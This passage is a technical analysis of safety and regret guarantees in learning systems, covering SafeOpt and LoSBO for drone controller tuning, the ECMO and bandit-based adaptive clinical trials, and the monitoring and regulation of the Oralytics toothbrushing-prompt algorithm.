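SafeOpt, which Sui and others introduced in 2015, starts from a safety limit instead of a regret bound. It tunes a few controller settings by testing them on the real machine, and it tests only settings that it predicts to be safe. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, adapted it for robots. Their version works as follows:

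1. Start with a setting known to be safe and measure its performance.
2. Fit a Gaussian process to all measurements so far. This statistical model assumes that similar settings perform similarly. For every candidate setting, it gives a predicted performance and a standard deviation.
3. Call a setting safe if its prediction minus β standard deviations is above the safety threshold.
4. Among the safe settings, find those that might be the best and those whose measurement might show that further settings are safe.
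5. Test whichever of these has the widest range of uncertainty, then return to step 2.

SafeOpt looks for the best setting it can reach through a series of settings it already predicts to be safe. If a better one lies beyond an unsafe region, SafeOpt may never find it. If the operator then keeps using the setting SafeOpt found, regret against the best setting overall grows linearly. That loss may be acceptable if it avoids a crash, but it violates a logarithmic bound on that regret.

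Berkenkamp and colleagues tested the method on a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, a small helicopter with four rotors. The method tuned two numbers that determine how strongly the drone corrects its position and speed. In each test, the drone had five seconds to move one metre sideways. The method could choose from 10,000 combinations of the two numbers, some of which were certain to cause a crash. The safety threshold was based on 95% of the initial controller's score, because with a threshold equal to that score, the method could not have classified any neighbouring setting as safe.

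In 30 tests, the algorithm found a much smoother and faster controller without trying any setting below the threshold. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation, which uses the same kind of model without the safety rule, would have started with a setting that makes the drone unstable. Still, 30 tests are limited evidence. If they were independent, the lack of violations would rule out only violation rates above about 10% per test, with 95% confidence.

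The threshold also applies to performance, not directly to crashes. Berkenkamp and colleagues argue that an unstable controller usually performs much worse in a long enough test. A later paper, *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016), adds separate safety functions with their own limits. It proves that, with high probability, no tested setting breaks any of the limits, provided that the noise has light tails and each safety function has a bounded norm.

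### The constant nobody knows

The norm measures how strongly a function varies, given the kind of smoothness the model assumes. The safety guarantee requires the β in step 3 to be at least the sum of B, an upper limit on this norm, and a term for noise and confidence. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, report that nobody knows how to derive such a limit from ordinary engineering knowledge. All the implementations they know of use a rule of thumb, such as β = 2, 3 or 4. The drone tests used β = 2, so the theorem does not cover them.

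To measure the effect, Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 artificial performance functions, each with a norm of 10, and ran each version of the algorithm 10,000 times on each function. A correct β would be above 10 for these functions. The versions that calculate β from B allowed a 1% chance of error.

| Version | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst function | Runs that did not start exploring |
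|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 4.0% | 28.6% | 1.9% |
| B = 2.5 (too low) | 0.9% | 13.4% | 3.2% |
| B = 10 (correct) | 0 | 0 | 30.4% |
| B = 20 (too high) | 0 | 0 | 68.3% |
| LoSBO | 0 | 0 | 0.02% |

With the correct limit, the guarantee held, but nearly a third of the runs never started exploring. When the limit was doubled as a precaution, more than two thirds of the runs never started. An engineer cannot find a good value by trial and error, because the trials could damage the machine. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that methods of this type cannot be made reliably safe in practice while their safety depends on this limit.

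LoSBO is the remedy that Fiedler and colleagues propose. It keeps the Gaussian process for choosing informative tests but not for deciding what is safe. For safety, it uses a limit E on the measurement error and a limit S on how fast performance can change with the setting. After measuring a performance y, it adds every setting within distance d for which

$$y - E - S\,d \ \ge\ \text{threshold}$$

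Suppose a gain of 0.30 has a measured score of 80, the measurement error is at most 2, the score changes by at most 100 per unit of gain, and the safety threshold is 70. A gain that differs from 0.30 by d then scores at least 80 − 2 − 100d. This is at least 70 for any d up to 0.08, so gains from 0.22 to 0.38 are safe. If the limits on the error and the rate of change are correct, this is certain, not just highly probable. The designer can also adjust β freely, because it no longer affects safety. However, Fiedler and colleagues have no proof that LoSBO will explore far enough to find a good setting.

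An engineer can judge a maximum slope more easily than a norm, but may still get it wrong. If the score in the example could fall by 400 per unit of gain, a setting 0.08 away might score only 46. In their experiments, Fiedler and colleagues calculated the slope from the true function and added 10%, which nobody could do for a real robot. According to *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025), the slope and the noise limit are also unknown, and the slope is about as hard to estimate as the norm. Its method, like that of the earlier *PACSBO* (2024), estimates the norm from data instead. An estimate from early tests is useful only if the function behaves similarly in the untested region, so the method still needs an assumption about that region.

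### Violations on real robots

Researchers have often tuned real robots without a safety rule of this kind. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) lists 57 papers with hardware experiments that used Bayesian optimization without extensions, and puts safe exploration in a separate category.

*SEVI* (2026) directly counts unsafe events throughout training as a robot learns to plug in a USB connector, with three separate three-hour sessions for each method. The robot started with demonstrations and had a recovery policy and a learned model of risk. The new method had 57.1% fewer unsafe events than SQRL, an earlier method, which still leaves about 43 for every 100 under SQRL. Three sessions per method are also too few to assess bad runs.

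Limits on a robot's movements can make the assumption of bounded costs more realistic. In *Task-Space Imitation Guidance for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026), early exploration sometimes drives a robot arm towards unsafe regions. The software scales down the arm's commands, and if the arm stays outside its permitted workspace for several steps in a row, it ends the episode and resets the arm. These measures turn some potentially damaging mistakes into short episodes that do little harm. But the experiment adds no penalty to the reward for leaving the workspace, so regret would include only the reward lost in that episode. An assessor would need the separate count of violations to know how often the arm left the workspace.

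The table applies the earlier checks to both guarantees.

| Check | Theorem of Wang and colleagues | SafeOpt |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | Unspecified polynomials, so nobody can calculate the bound for a given robot | No logarithmic bound; safety depends on a norm that engineers cannot derive |
| Count of serious mistakes | No direct limit; every burn-in episode may be bad | With high probability none, if the norm and noise limits are correct |
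| Bad runs | Covers the average only; if the ball misses the true values, losses can continue to the end | A small failure probability if the limits are correct; up to 28.6% of runs with β = 2 in simulation |
| Recovery | Assumes a reset after every episode and bounded costs | Tries to avoid damage; provides no way to recover if a prediction is wrong |
| Safety limit | None, unless the designer includes harm in the cost | A performance threshold for every test, with separate safety measures in the 2016 version |

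## Judging a claim about a learning medical system

In 1985, Robert Bartlett and colleagues at the University of Michigan reported a trial in newborns whose lungs had failed. The trial shifted assignments towards whichever treatment was getting better results. The new treatment was extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), in which a machine outside the body adds oxygen to the blood. All eleven infants who received ECMO survived, and the one infant who received conventional care died.

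### The ECMO trials

Bartlett's group assigned treatments by a rule that works like drawing balls from an urn:

1. Start with one ball for each treatment.
2. For each infant, draw a ball, give that treatment and put the ball back.
3. If the infant survives, add a ball for the same treatment. If the infant dies, add a ball for the other one.

The first infant drew ECMO and survived, and the second drew conventional care and died. The urn then held three ECMO balls and one ball for conventional care. If every later infant on ECMO survives, the chance of drawing ECMO ten more times in a row is 3/4 × 4/5 × … × 12/13 = 3/13, or about 23%. The rule was therefore fairly likely to produce a very uneven split.

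Critics objected that one infant's outcome is very weak evidence about conventional care. Even if conventional care saved 95% of such infants, the one infant who received it would have had a 5% chance of dying. If the treatment had made no difference, a simple test that ignores the urn gives a 1 in 12 chance (about 8%) that the only death would be the infant on conventional care, which is above the usual 5% significance threshold. A second adaptive trial, in Boston in 1989, had a larger comparison group. According to *Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) in pediatric congenital heart disease*, 28 of 29 infants survived on ECMO and 6 of 10 on conventional care. *Pediatric ECMO Research* reports that both trials led to controversy over how the researchers randomised infants and obtained consent.

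British researchers then ran a conventional trial with two groups of nearly equal size and published the results in 1996. Of 93 infants referred to an ECMO centre, 30 died, compared with 54 of 92 who stayed on conventional care. Survival was 68% against 41%, a difference of 27 percentage points. In the raw 1985 results, the difference was 100 points. The two trials are not strictly comparable, because they enrolled different infants and the British figures include some who were referred but never received ECMO.

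Both sides of the dispute can cite the British trial. It provided convincing evidence and a realistic estimate of ECMO's benefit, but 24 more infants died in the conventional group than in the ECMO group, and the 1985 trial had already correctly favoured ECMO.

The urn rule came with no proof of logarithmic regret, and its regret is in fact linear unless one treatment never fails. In a long trial, the share x of ECMO balls settles where the share of new ECMO balls is also x:

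$$x = x\,p_E + (1-x)(1-p_C) \quad\Rightarrow\quad x = \frac{1-p_C}{(1-p_E)+(1-p_C)}$$

Here p_E and p_C are the survival rates on ECMO and on conventional care. With the British survival rates, about 35% of infants would continue to receive conventional care, however many were treated. For treatments A and B, with cure rates of 70% and 60%, 43% of patients would continue to receive B. Compared with giving everyone A, that loses 43 cures per thousand patients, only slightly fewer than the 50 lost by choosing treatments with a coin toss.

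Logarithmic regret makes the problem with the evidence worse, because the learner gives the worse treatment to even fewer patients. At the Lai–Robbins rate of 44 ln T, about 407 patients get B in a trial of 10,000, and about 611 in a trial of a million. The second trial is a hundred times as large, but the standard error of B's cure rate falls only from 2.4 to 2.0 percentage points. With equal groups, it would fall to a tenth.

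### Patients helped and power lost

Villar, Bowden and Wason (2015), in *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials*, measured this trade-off by simulation. Their trial had 148 patients and compared a control with a 30% success rate to a new treatment with a 50% success rate. They simulated each allocation rule 10,000 times and used a one-sided test at the 5% level.

| Allocation rule | Patients on the better treatment | Expected successes | Power |
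|---|---|---|---|
| Equal randomisation | 50% | 59.2 | 81% |
| Thompson sampling | 69% | 64.9 | 80% |
| UCB1 | 72% | 66.0 | 80% |
| Best record so far | 78% | 67.8 | 23% |
| Gittins index | 86% | 70.2 | 36% |
| New treatment for everyone | 100% | 74.0 | n/a |

The Gittins index is a score for each treatment, and the doctor uses the treatment with the highest score. A treatment's score is the known success rate that another treatment would need for the doctor to be indifferent between the two. The score takes into account what the doctor could learn by using the treatment again, so a treatment tried on few patients scores higher than its record alone would justify.

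Compared with equal randomisation, the Gittins index reduces regret from 14.8 successes to 3.8, but power falls from 81% to 36%. The rule permanently stopped using the better treatment in only 0.35% of runs. In most trials it therefore treats patients well but leaves the researchers unable to show that the new treatment works.

UCB1 seems to avoid this problem, partly because its large bonus makes it explore so much. But the comparison makes it look slightly better than it is. When the two treatments were equally good, 6.2% of UCB1 runs led to a false claim of a difference, against 5.2% with equal randomisation. A test strict enough to remove this excess would also reduce UCB1's power.

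Adaptive rules also bias the estimates. Under the Gittins index, the control's observed success rate averaged 23%, compared with a true rate of 30%. The new treatment's average was almost exactly right, so the estimated benefit was 27 percentage points instead of 20. Villar and colleagues explain that a treatment with unlucky early results gets no more patients, so its average stays too low, while one with lucky early results gets more patients and its average falls back towards the truth.

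### Replies from defenders of adaptive trials

Much of the loss of power comes from having too few patients on the control, which designers can prevent. In a trial of four treatments with 423 patients, Villar and colleagues gave every fourth patient the control and used the Gittins index for the rest. One treatment worked for 50% of patients and the other three, including the control, for 30%. This design had 182 expected successes and 92.5% power, compared with 148 and 81% for equal randomisation. UCB1 had 172 expected successes and 88% power. With several treatments, an adaptive trial can therefore have both more expected successes and more power than equal randomisation.

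The design with the highest power in this comparison cannot have a logarithmic regret bound, because its reserved control group makes regret grow linearly with the number of patients. If the control is 20 percentage points worse than the best treatment, giving it to a quarter of patients loses an average of 0.05 successes per patient, however long the trial runs. In 423 patients that is about 21 successes, most of the 29 that the design loses compared with giving everyone the best treatment.

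Rare diseases are another argument for adaptive allocation, because few future patients would be harmed by the weaker evidence it produces. Villar and colleagues simulated a trial with 80 patients and four treatments, whose success rates ranged from 30% to 60%. Even equal randomisation had only 30% power, so the trial would probably have been inconclusive. A version of the Gittins index for short trials raised the expected number of successes from 36 to 43.

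Other papers try to improve the statistics while keeping the adaptive rule. *Efficient Inference Without Trading-off Regret in Bandits* (2021) proposes a test for Thompson sampling based on the probabilities with which the algorithm assigns treatments. *Constrained Markov decision processes for response-adaptive procedures in clinical trials* (2024) treats the choice of allocation rule as an optimisation problem with explicit constraints. Both approaches aim for more than low regret, because a trial also has to produce usable evidence.

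### Delayed outcomes

The bandit theorems assume that the learner sees each patient's result before treating the next. That is realistic when outcomes come quickly or patients arrive slowly, as Villar and colleagues point out, but many trials meet neither condition.

A fixed delay in results adds a constant loss, so the total still grows like ln T. Suppose 130 patients arrive before the first patient's result is known. A learner that tests A and B equally and then chooses one must treat 130 more patients before the last test results arrive. If it splits them equally, 65 receive B and the trial loses 6.5 more cures. This extra loss is the same in a longer trial.

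If results take longer to arrive than the enrolment period lasts, the learner cannot adapt. A cancer trial that enrols patients for two years and measures five-year survival assigns every patient a treatment before the first full result arrives. The algorithm then does no better than its initial rule, and a regret bound that assumes immediate results does not apply. Designers can use an earlier sign, such as tumour shrinkage, but the bound then limits the loss in tumour shrinkage, not in survival.

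### Changing patient populations

Suppose treatment A cures 70 of its first 100 patients and treatment B cures 60 of its first 100. Then 800 sicker patients arrive, of whom A cures 50% and B cures 40%. Because A has the better record so far, the learner gives it to 760 of them and gives B to the other 40. Overall, A has cured 450 of 860 patients (52%) and B has cured 76 of 140 (54%). B has the better overall record, although A's cure rate was 10 percentage points higher in both periods.

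An algorithm that uses only the overall record may switch to B. Equal random assignment throughout would have given both treatments the same mix of patients and prevented this error. Villar and colleagues list patient drift among the reasons to randomise. They also warn that rules like the Gittins index are deterministic, so a sponsor who can predict the next treatment could choose which patient to enrol for it.

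A logarithmic regret bound no longer holds if the better treatment can become the worse one. Suppose a learner gives B to 611 of a million patients, and divide the million into 1,222 blocks of about 818. On average, at least half of the blocks contain nobody on B, so at least one block has a 50% or greater chance of containing nobody on B. If B begins to cure 80% of patients at the start of that block, the learner has at least a 50% chance of not trying B, and so missing the change, before the block ends. B's cure rate is now 0.10 above the other treatment's, so the expected loss is at least 0.5 × 818 × 0.10, or about 41 cures. For T patients, this lower limit grows like T/ln T, which is almost linear.

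The same calculation guarantees that a trial of 10,000 patients loses less than one cure. In a trial of ordinary size, the error caused by a changing mix of patients is therefore the more serious concern. For a system that treats patients indefinitely, a change in the best treatment matters more, especially if the learner has permanently dropped the other treatment.

### Differences between patients

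A learner that ignores the blood marker from the earlier example has linear regret against a doctor who uses the marker to prescribe, even if its regret against "A for everyone" is logarithmic.

A learner that uses patient characteristics can sometimes keep the logarithmic rate even when it is compared with the best treatment for each type of patient. Suppose treatment A is better for younger patients and B for older ones, and the difference shrinks steadily to zero at some age that the learner has to find. After t patients, its estimate of that age is off by about 1/√t. Only patients between the estimated and true ages get the wrong treatment. They make up about 1/√t of all patients, and each loses at most about 1/√t. The average loss is therefore about 1/t per patient, and the total over T patients grows like ln T.

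This argument assumes that the model is correct and that patients' ages are spread fairly evenly around the age at which the best treatment changes. If the model omits a third characteristic that matters, the learner may keep giving some patients the wrong treatment forever. Its regret then grows linearly relative to a policy that uses that characteristic.

### Harms of unequal severity

A bandit algorithm needs a single score for each patient, so someone has to decide how many lost cures a serious side effect counts as. Suppose again that A causes a serious side effect in 20% of patients and B in 5%. If a side effect counts as half a lost cure, A scores 0.025 higher, but if it counts as a whole one, B scores 0.05 higher. They score the same if it counts as two thirds of a lost cure.

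The regret bound stays logarithmic as long as these weights are fixed and leave a gap between the best treatment's score and the others. But a weight of 0.6 leaves a gap of only 0.01, which makes UCB1's bound ten times as large as for a gap of 0.10. A developer who reports a regret bound for a medical score should also report who chose the weights and whether reasonable alternatives would change which treatment scores best.

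### How Oralytics decides when to send a prompt

Oralytics is a phone app that sends people prompts to brush their teeth. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes its use with patients of dental clinics in Los Angeles. Each of the 79 participants received an electric toothbrush with sensors. Twice a day for 70 days, an online learning algorithm decided whether to send a prompt, for a total of 140 decisions per person. The trial ran from September 2023 to July 2024.

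The algorithm is a modified form of Thompson sampling:

1. Before each decision, record the time of day, how well the participant has brushed over the past week, how many prompts they have received and whether they opened the app the day before.
2. Use a linear model to estimate how much a prompt would help in this situation, including the uncertainty of the estimate.
3. Convert the estimate into a probability and send the prompt with that probability.
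4. Every Sunday, update the model with all participants' data.

The reward is the number of seconds of good brushing minus a penalty for prompts that might make later ones less effective. The penalty is needed because the rounds are not independent. Someone who gets too many prompts may start to ignore them.

All participants share one model, although people respond differently. The algorithm's prior noise variance is 3,878, a standard deviation of about 62 seconds. If one person received 70 prompts in 140 decisions, the estimated effect of a prompt would have a standard error of about 10.5 seconds. Pooling 72 people would reduce it to about 1.2 seconds, if the results are independent and the effect is the same for everyone. In simulations after the trial, Trella and colleagues found a consistent but very small benefit from pooling, with an average of 69.7 seconds of brushing compared with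 69.4 for separate models.

### The limits on the probabilities

Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials*, give the function that turns the estimated benefit x into a probability:

$$\rho(x) = L_{\min} + \frac{L_{\max}-L_{\min}}{\left[1 + c\,e^{-bx}\right]^k}$$

The learner averages ρ(x) over the values of x that are plausible given its data. The probability of a prompt stays between L_min and L_max, however little uncertainty remains about x. Between these limits, ρ is smooth, so a small change in the data changes the probability only slightly, which makes the results easier to replicate.

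Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues describe both limits only as "bounded away from 0 and 1". *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care* (2022), which dates from the design stage, used 0.1 and 0.9 in its simulations. *reBandit* (2024) gives limits of 0.2 and 0.8 for MiWaves, a related app that aims to reduce cannabis use among young adults. An assessor should therefore not assume that the MiWaves limits apply to Oralytics without confirming it.

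Any such limit makes regret grow linearly with the number of rounds. If the worse action always keeps a probability of at least 0.2 and the gap is 0.1, the expected loss is at least 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 per round, or 20 per thousand rounds. With a minimum probability of 0.1, it is at least 10 per thousand rounds. The table compares the first case with the earlier estimate of UCB1's regret under average luck.

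| Rounds | Minimum regret with a limit of 0.2 | UCB1, average luck |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 25 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 88 |
| 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 249 |

The first column of losses leaves out the loss from learning which action is better, so the real loss would be higher. Even so, the linear rate adds little loss in the first thousand rounds. Oralytics made about 11,000 decisions, and over that many, the limits could cause noticeably more loss than UCB1. For a system meant to run for years, the designers could remove or narrow the limits after the trial.

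The result also depends on which policy the system is compared with. Regret could still be logarithmic against the best policy that must respect the same limits. A developer could truthfully report such a bound for a system that sends one useless prompt in every five forever.

### What the designers gain

With these limits, each action is used at least 2,000 times on average in 10,000 decisions. At the Lai–Robbins rate for A and B, the worse action would be used about 407 times. If outcomes are equally variable under both actions, a 20/80 split needs about 1.6 times as many decisions as an equal split to estimate the difference between their average outcomes with the same precision, and a 1/99 split needs about 25 times as many.

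Researchers also know the probability of every decision, so they can correct for the algorithm choosing some actions more often than others by giving more weight to actions that were unlikely. With a minimum probability of 0.2, no decision gets a weight above 5. With a minimum of 0.01, some would get a weight of 100, and a few unusual evenings could dominate the result. This correction is impossible for a deterministic algorithm like UCB1.

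Random assignment also protects against an unlucky start. If each action always has at least a 0.2 probability of being chosen, the chance that the better action goes unused for 50 rounds in a row is at most about 1 in 70,000. The learner also keeps collecting data that can reveal a change in how people respond.

These advantages justify the extra loss when a wrong decision means an unnecessary phone notification, but they would not justify giving a fifth of patients a drug that had already proved much more dangerous. Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues note that when actions such as giving drugs can have harmful side effects, designers restrict which actions are available based on the patient's current condition. These restrictions have to take priority over the minimum probability.

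### Monitoring

The Oralytics team classified problems by their consequences. Trella, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions*, describe three levels of severity:

- Red problems harm participants or make the data useless, for example far too many prompts.
- Yellow problems stop the algorithm from learning or from choosing actions properly, for example missing sensor data.
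- Green problems need only documentation so that analysts can allow for them later.

The most serious checks covered the number of prompts and whether probabilities stayed within their limits. Staff did these checks by hand for Oralytics, while MiWaves used automatic alerts. Neither trial detected a violation of either kind.

Ordinary software failures were more common. The Oralytics learning service went down in November 2023 and again in January 2024, affecting 23 and 24 participants. Their phones followed the most recent schedule of prompts, which the system had prepared for such cases. When the system could not build a schedule, it sent each prompt with probability 0.5. When data were missing or malformed, it stored them but didn't learn from them.

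Some failures were more damaging. The central software once failed to wait for all the schedules and sent blank ones to some participants, who received no prompts until the team fixed the fault on the next business day. In a separate fault, the system saved seven participants' data incorrectly, and the researchers had to exclude them from the analysis. In MiWaves, a mismatch in the list of active participants caused one person to receive the decision intended for another. Regret theorems do not cover such failures, because they assume that the system carries out the chosen action and records the right result.

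The monitoring also has a gap. Trella and colleagues define a threat to learning as a technical failure and explicitly exclude causes such as a bad starting point or a change in the population. A learner that settled on the wrong action would therefore pass these checks as long as its software worked. Detecting this error requires a comparison group or an analysis of the randomised decisions.

### Did Oralytics learn, and did it help?

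Trella and colleagues rebuilt the trial in simulation to test whether the algorithm had learned anything. For each of 16 situations, they removed the effect of prompts in that situation and ran the algorithm 500 times. If the algorithm's estimates in the real trial looked like those from the simulations, they probably reflected only noise.

In some situations the algorithm seemed to have really learned whether prompts helped. It found that they helped in the evening for people who had brushed poorly, received few prompts and not opened the app the day before, and that they did not help in the morning for people who were already brushing well and using the app. But for poor brushers in the morning who had received more prompts and had not opened the app, the apparent benefit matched what the simulations produced by chance.

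These results do not show that Oralytics improved brushing, because every participant used the system and there was no comparison group without it. The main aim of the trial was to estimate the immediate effect of a prompt. The random decisions allow researchers to do this, but that analysis is left to separate work and is not in the deployment paper.

A follow-up trial is meant to answer the broader question. In Veeva's *Personalized digital coaching for oral hygiene adherence*, both groups receive standard instruction, and one also receives Oralytics coaching. The main outcome is the change in brushing over 19 weeks. Tundra Space's *Personalized Digital Behavior Change Interventions to Optimize Oral Hygiene Behaviors* lists a planned enrolment of 230 people and a completion date of September 2027.

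### What regulators ask for

The first Oralytics trial did not have to meet the standards for a medical device. According to its registry entry, it involved no device regulated by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and had no data monitoring committee. The US National Institutes of Health, which funded the trial, did require the researchers to register the design in advance, so Trella and colleagues specified the algorithm and its backup procedures before the trial and avoided improvised changes during it.

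A device that keeps learning after approval raises a different problem, because each update may change the product that FDA reviewed. In December 2024, FDA issued final guidance on predetermined change control plans for devices that use AI. A developer can submit such a plan with the original application and then make the planned changes without a new application for each one. The plan must describe the changes, explain how the developer will build, test and release them, and assess their benefits and risks. It can include updates the software makes automatically.

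Under such a plan, each new version of a learner that updates every Sunday would have to pass tests before release. A logarithmic regret bound limits the average loss over a whole run, so it cannot show that next Sunday's version will perform acceptably. A policy certificate would be closer to what the plan requires because it limits how far the current policy falls short of the optimal one, but its assumptions would need to be checked on real patients.

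The main international document on adaptive trials is E20, a draft guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which coordinates drug regulation. ICH's *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025) reached the consultation stage in June 2025. FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025) presents the same text as a draft marked "Not for implementation". E20 therefore shows what regulators are likely to expect but is not yet a set of rules.

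The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E20 adaptive designs for clinical trials* covers confirmatory trials whose design may change in pre-specified ways after an interim analysis. A bandit that changes its allocation after every patient is a much more extreme case. pharmaphorum's *On the ICH E20 draft guideline (2025) for adaptive clinical trials* summarises the main requirements as control of false positives, sound estimates of the treatment effect and protection of the trial's integrity. Simulations by Villar and colleagues show that a rule with low regret can estimate treatment effects poorly and can require a special test to control false positives.

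Eglovitch (2026), in *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline*, reports companies' complaint that the draft would require sponsors to do more to justify an adaptive design than a conventional one. But the disagreement is about how much justification is reasonable, and a regret bound would provide little of that justification.

Neither the FDA guidance on change plans nor the E20 draft makes a regret bound a criterion for approval. A developer could still include one to explain why it chose the algorithm. Evidence about how the system affects patients would have to come from tests of each version, simulations of the planned trial and results in people.

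The table applies the earlier checks to a trial of two treatments that uses a bandit algorithm, and to Oralytics.

| Check | Adaptive trial | Oralytics |
|---|---|---|
| Rate | Can be logarithmic if the better treatment stays the same and delays are short; linear if the design reserves a share of patients for a worse control | Linear, because both actions keep a minimum probability |
| Constant | Depends on an unknown gap and on how the score weighs side effects | At least the minimum probability times the gap, in every round |
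| Count of serious mistakes | Patients on the worse treatment, whose number the algorithm may limit only loosely | Mainly too many or too few prompts, which staff check daily |
| Bad runs | The Gittins index dropped the better treatment in 0.35% of simulated runs, and choosing the best record so far did so in 17% | Neither action can drop out, but software failures can interrupt the prompts |
| Recovery | The learner can correct itself, but a patient's injury may be permanent | A wrong prompt does little harm, although too many may make people ignore later ones |
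| Safety limit | None unless the designers add one | Limits on the number of prompts and on probabilities, with no violation detected |
| Evidence afterwards | Low power and biased estimates are possible unless enough patients receive the control | Known probabilities allow estimates of a prompt's effect; a controlled trial has to show the overall benefit |
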